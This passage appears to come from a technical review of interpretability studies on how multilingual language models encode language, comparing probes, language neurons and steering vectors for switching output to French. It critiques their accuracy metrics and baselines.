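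δ · γ̄ / √(δᵀ Cov(γ) δ)

The square of the correlation is the share of the variation in score changes that the direction explains. If the correlation were 0.5, the English–French direction would explain a quarter of the variation in how the 32,000 scores change when the text switches to French. Neither Jiang and colleagues nor Park and colleagues report this number, though they already had all the passages and vectors needed to compute it.

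### Probes for five languages

Another approach is to train a probe on sentences and then examine what it has learned, as JaeSeong Kim and Suan Lee did in *How Language Directions Align with Token Geometry in Multilingual LLMs*. They studied six models: Llama-3.1-8B, OpenMath2-8B, Qwen2.5-7B, Qwen2.5-Math-7B, OpenR1-7B and GPT-OSS-20B. They used 5,000 training sentences and 2,500 test sentences in each of English, Spanish, Chinese, French and German. At every layer, they trained a linear probe to identify a sentence's language from the model's vector for its last token.

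Before the first layer, average accuracy was between 18% and 20%, no better than guessing among five languages. After the first layer, it was between 92.8% and 99.8%. For French, it was at least 99.6% in five of the models and 90.7% in GPT-OSS-20B.

Kim and Lee suggest that separating languages in the first layer is inherent in the architecture of these models. A simpler explanation for the jump is that the last token's vector represents only that token until the first layer adds information from the words before it. If all the sentences end in the same token, such as a full stop or an end marker, the vector contains nothing about their language before that layer. After it, a single earlier word such as "les" or "und" may be enough to identify the language.

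The paper's summary reports an average accuracy of 99.8%, but its table shows averages over all layers ranging from 85.5% for GPT-OSS-20B to 96.2% for Llama-3.1-8B. A nonlinear probe did little better than the linear one, except in GPT-OSS-20B. This is good evidence that a linear probe can usually identify the language of a sentence from these vectors.

High accuracy is much weaker evidence about which cue the probe uses, because accents, function words, spelling patterns and an abstract language variable could each produce it. To identify the cue, Kim and Lee compared each language's probe direction with the vectors of the output tokens. They assigned every token to the language whose direction had the highest cosine with it. For each language, they chose the layer at which it received the most tokens and calculated what percentage of those tokens belonged to it. For French, the percentage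 was between 0.8% and 1.0% in all six models, and they concluded that models do not distinguish languages by surface features.

A low match for French was to be expected, because their rule looks for special characters such as accents, and "maison" has none. The match also has to be compared with what a random set of tokens would score. Kim and Lee do not give this baseline, but their table allows an estimate for the three models that share Qwen2.5's tokenizer:

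| Language and model | Share of vocabulary assigned to the language | Match within that share | Matching tokens as a share of the vocabulary |
|---|---|---|---|
| French, Qwen2.5-7B | 33.9% | 0.8% | 0.27% |
| French, Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 46.0% | 0.8% | 0.37% |
| French, OpenR1-7B | 64.7% | 0.8% | 0.52% |
| Chinese, Qwen2.5-7B | 23.1% | 17.7% | 4.1% |
| Chinese, Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 57.4% | 15.7% | 9.0% |
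| Chinese, OpenR1-7B | 67.4% | 15.9% | 10.7% |

The last column is the product of the two before it. The rule counts at least 0.52% of OpenR1-7B's vocabulary as French. Qwen2.5-7B has the same vocabulary, so a random set of its tokens would have an expected match of at least 0.52%. The observed 0.8% is at most about 1.5 times as high. For Chinese, the expected match is at least 10.7%, and the observed 17.7% is at most about 1.7 times as high.

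The Chinese result is more revealing because Chinese characters are an obvious cue, yet the match is not far above what random tokens could achieve. It seems more likely that the comparison is too crude than that the probe's direction for Chinese has little to do with Chinese characters. The comparison is between directions from inside the model and output vectors, which may not use the same coordinates. If it can barely detect Chinese script, its low value for French is not evidence that the French direction is unrelated to accents or spelling.

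The same problem affects the paper's other main finding. The match for Chinese averages 16.43% in the Qwen-based models, which had much more Chinese training text, and 3.90% in the two English-centric models. Kim and Lee attribute the difference to how training data shapes the models' internal geometry. But Qwen's vocabulary probably also contains a larger share of Chinese tokens, which would raise the match even for random directions.

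### Neurons and features for single languages

Probes only read a model's vectors, whereas changing the vectors shows whether the output depends on them. Work on controlling the output language began with individual neurons, as Gurgurov and colleagues (2026) recount in *CLaS-Bench*. In 2024, Zhao and colleagues found that setting certain neurons to zero suppressed a particular language. Kojima and colleagues ranked neurons by how well they distinguished languages and replaced their values to steer the output. Tang and colleagues used an entropy measure, like the one Verma and colleagues later applied to script, to select neurons that are active mostly for a few languages. They then switched the output language by zeroing the neurons for one language and setting those for another to their average values.

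In 2025, Deng and colleagues used sparse autoencoders to identify features specific to one language, and found that removing them mainly harmed the model's performance in that language. Chou, Liu and colleagues (2025) also used sparse autoencoders in *Causal Language Control in Multilingual Transformers via Sparse Feature Steering*, where they changed a single feature to steer models toward a target language. They tested this on 500 English prompts, using a language identification program to check whether each output was in the target language. CLaS-Bench reports that they succeeded up to 90% of the time.

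To check whether steering preserved the meaning, Chou and colleagues used a multilingual encoder to measure the similarity between the English prompt and the steered output. Outputs in the wrong language scored zero. This score shows whether the output stays on topic, but it is a poor measure of whether the model answers the question, because a French translation of the prompt would score higher than a good answer.

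### Steering answers into French

CLaS-Bench compares these methods on the same task. It has 70 open-ended questions, such as how to introduce yourself as a medieval knight at a royal banquet, in each of 32 languages. Native speakers corrected the machine translations. A model receives a question in one language and should answer in another. A language identification program checks the language of the answer. Another language model, Qwen-3-8B, rates the answer's relevance and coherence as 0, 1 or 2, regardless of its language.

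Gurgurov and colleagues compared eight methods of steering a model toward a target language, including plain instructions such as "Respond in French". The simplest vector they tested was a mean difference. They averaged the model's internal vectors over 10 million tokens of web text in each language, subtracted the source average from the target average, and added the result at one layer while the model wrote. The table gives the results for French as the target language, with relevance scores as percentages of the maximum.

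| Method | Llama-3.1-8B: answers in French | Llama-3.1-8B: relevance | Aya-Expanse-8B: answers in French | Aya-Expanse-8B: relevance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction in English | 51.3% | 95.5 | 100.0% | 97.1 |
| Instruction in French | 51.8% | 93.5 | 100.0% | 98.5 |
| Mean difference | 98.2% | 94.8 | 99.2% | 95.1 |
| Language neurons | 96.6% | 96.4 | 100.0% | 95.2 |
| Direction of a linear probe | 89.0% | 90.4 | 8.9% | 93.1 |
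| Sparse-autoencoder features | 53.7% | 81.1 | not tested | not tested |
| Linear discriminant analysis | 13.6% | 82.8 | 3.2% | 95.3 |
| Principal components | 62.9% | 11.4 | 3.2% | 93.7 |

These figures average over all 32 source languages, including French. Questions already in French make up 1/32, or 3.1%, of the total, so a rate of 3.2% means the method did almost nothing. Llama's rate of 98.2% means that about 40 of its 2,240 answers were not in French. The paper shows the rates for each source language, including English, only as heatmaps.

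Steering with the mean difference works very well for French in both models, and the relevance of the output stays close to that achieved with instructions. It outperforms instructions only in Llama, which often did not change language when instructed to, whereas Aya always did.

Setting the language neurons to high values also works well for steering a model toward French. Verma and colleagues found that zeroing French neurons hardly affected how well two Llama models predicted French. The two results are compatible because the neurons can push a model toward French even if it can write French without them.

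The relevance score has to be read together with the share of answers in the right language. With the probe's direction, Aya's answers score 93.1 for relevance because most of them are good but in the wrong language. With the vectors from principal components (the 20 directions in which a language's vectors vary most), the program classifies 62.9% of Llama's answers as French, but their relevance is 11.4, which means that most of the answers are useless or incoherent.

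*What Roles Do System Prompts Really Assign?* (2026) ran into the same problem. To check their steering method, the researchers built a vector from the instruction "Always answer in French." At first, the vector counted as successful if the share of answers detected as French rose by at least 50 percentage points and their length stayed within 50% of normal. After inspecting garbled output from a Llama model, the researchers made the rule stricter, requiring each answer to be coherent and more than 12% of its words to be French function words. Counting function words is a better test of French than looking for accents, because English with French loanwords would fail it.

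The original length limit also favored some languages over others because the script counted tokens. Llama-3.1's tokenizer produces 36% more tokens per word in French than in English, which could use up most of the 50% margin.

### Why an accurate probe can steer badly

In Llama, linear probes identify the language with more than 99% accuracy from layer 14 onward. But adding a probe's direction to the model's vectors works less well than adding the mean difference, and in Aya it rarely changes the language to French. Gurgurov and colleagues suggest that the probes overfit to their training data. This may be part of the reason, but a perfectly trained probe could fail in the same way.

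Suppose English and French vectors differ on average by 10 on one coordinate, where each language has a standard deviation of 10, and by 1 on a second coordinate, where the standard deviation is 0.1. Linear discriminant analysis divides each difference by the variance, which gives weights of 10/100 = 0.1 and 1/0.01 = 100. The classifier relies almost entirely on the second coordinate because it separates the languages more reliably. Its direction, (0.1, 100), is about 84 degrees away from the mean difference, (10, 1). If the model's later layers use the first coordinate to produce words, the classifier can be right nearly every time while its direction has almost no effect as a steering vector.

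This is a practical example of the distinction Yao and colleagues draw between probes and difference vectors. A probe's direction is used to read the language from a vector, while the mean difference is how the vectors change with the language. The English–French direction is a probe for context vectors, so steering with it works only as well as the inverse covariance matrix converts it into a steering vector.

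Steering can also switch the language only partly. When Gurgurov and colleagues steered Llama toward German on a Spanish question about stress, using the mean difference produced a fluent German answer, while using the probe's direction produced mostly Spanish with words such as "Methodos" and "und" mixed in. The mixed answer resembles what the bundle reading predicts, that steering shifts the output toward a language's typical tokens without switching it to that language. One example is not enough to tell how common this is.

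### What a successful switch proves

Success rates of 98% or 99% are strong evidence that something in the mean-difference vector causes the model to write French, but the vector may also contain other differences between the French and English text. Gurgurov and colleagues computed it from untranslated web text, so the French and English pages may differ in topic and style. French also has more tokens per word.

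A contaminated vector can work as reliably as a pure one. Suppose the model switches to French once an added vector reaches a length of 1 along a pure language axis. If half of a vector's squared length comes from other properties, its cosine with that axis is 0.71, so it has to be about 1.4 times as long to cause the switch. Since researchers choose the strength that works best, they would see the same success rate for both vectors.

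A weak steering vector can also look strong because the model responds to its own output. Once an answer contains a few French words, the model tends to continue in French. If steering gave each sentence a 20% chance of switching the answer to French, and the model never switched back, 89% of the answers would be in French by the tenth sentence. Adding the vector only at the first word, or measuring its effect on a fixed text, would separate the vector's own effect from this feedback.

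Fluent French is evidence against the simplest version of the bundle reading. A vector that only favored rare, accented and lower-case tokens would also raise the scores of Portuguese and Czech words, so the answers would probably not be coherent French. But a bundle that also included French function words and common word endings could start an answer in French, and the model would then use its knowledge of French to continue it.

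Steering can succeed without an abstract language variable in other cases too. The vectors in *The Latin Substrate* change only the script and usually preserve the meaning. The "Always answer in French." vector is built from an English sentence, so it may represent an instruction rather than any property of French text.

Researchers could learn more about what the vector represents from the side effects of steering than from its success rate. For example, they could take a model that is already writing French and steer it further toward French. If the vector represented only language, moderate steering should hardly change the text. If it also represented rarity or a literary style, the model should use rarer or more formal words. A relevance score from 0 to 2 would not capture such changes, but measures of word frequency, capitals and verb tenses could.

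None of these studies compares its steering vector with the word-pair direction. The two come from different layers, so the cosine between them would mean little. Researchers could instead run the same English text with and without steering and subtract one final context vector from the other. Using the difference as δ in the correlation above would show how much of the change in token scores lies along the English–French direction. If that share were small even when the model switched to fluent French, the model would be changing languages mostly by means other than the direction that the 46 word pairs define.
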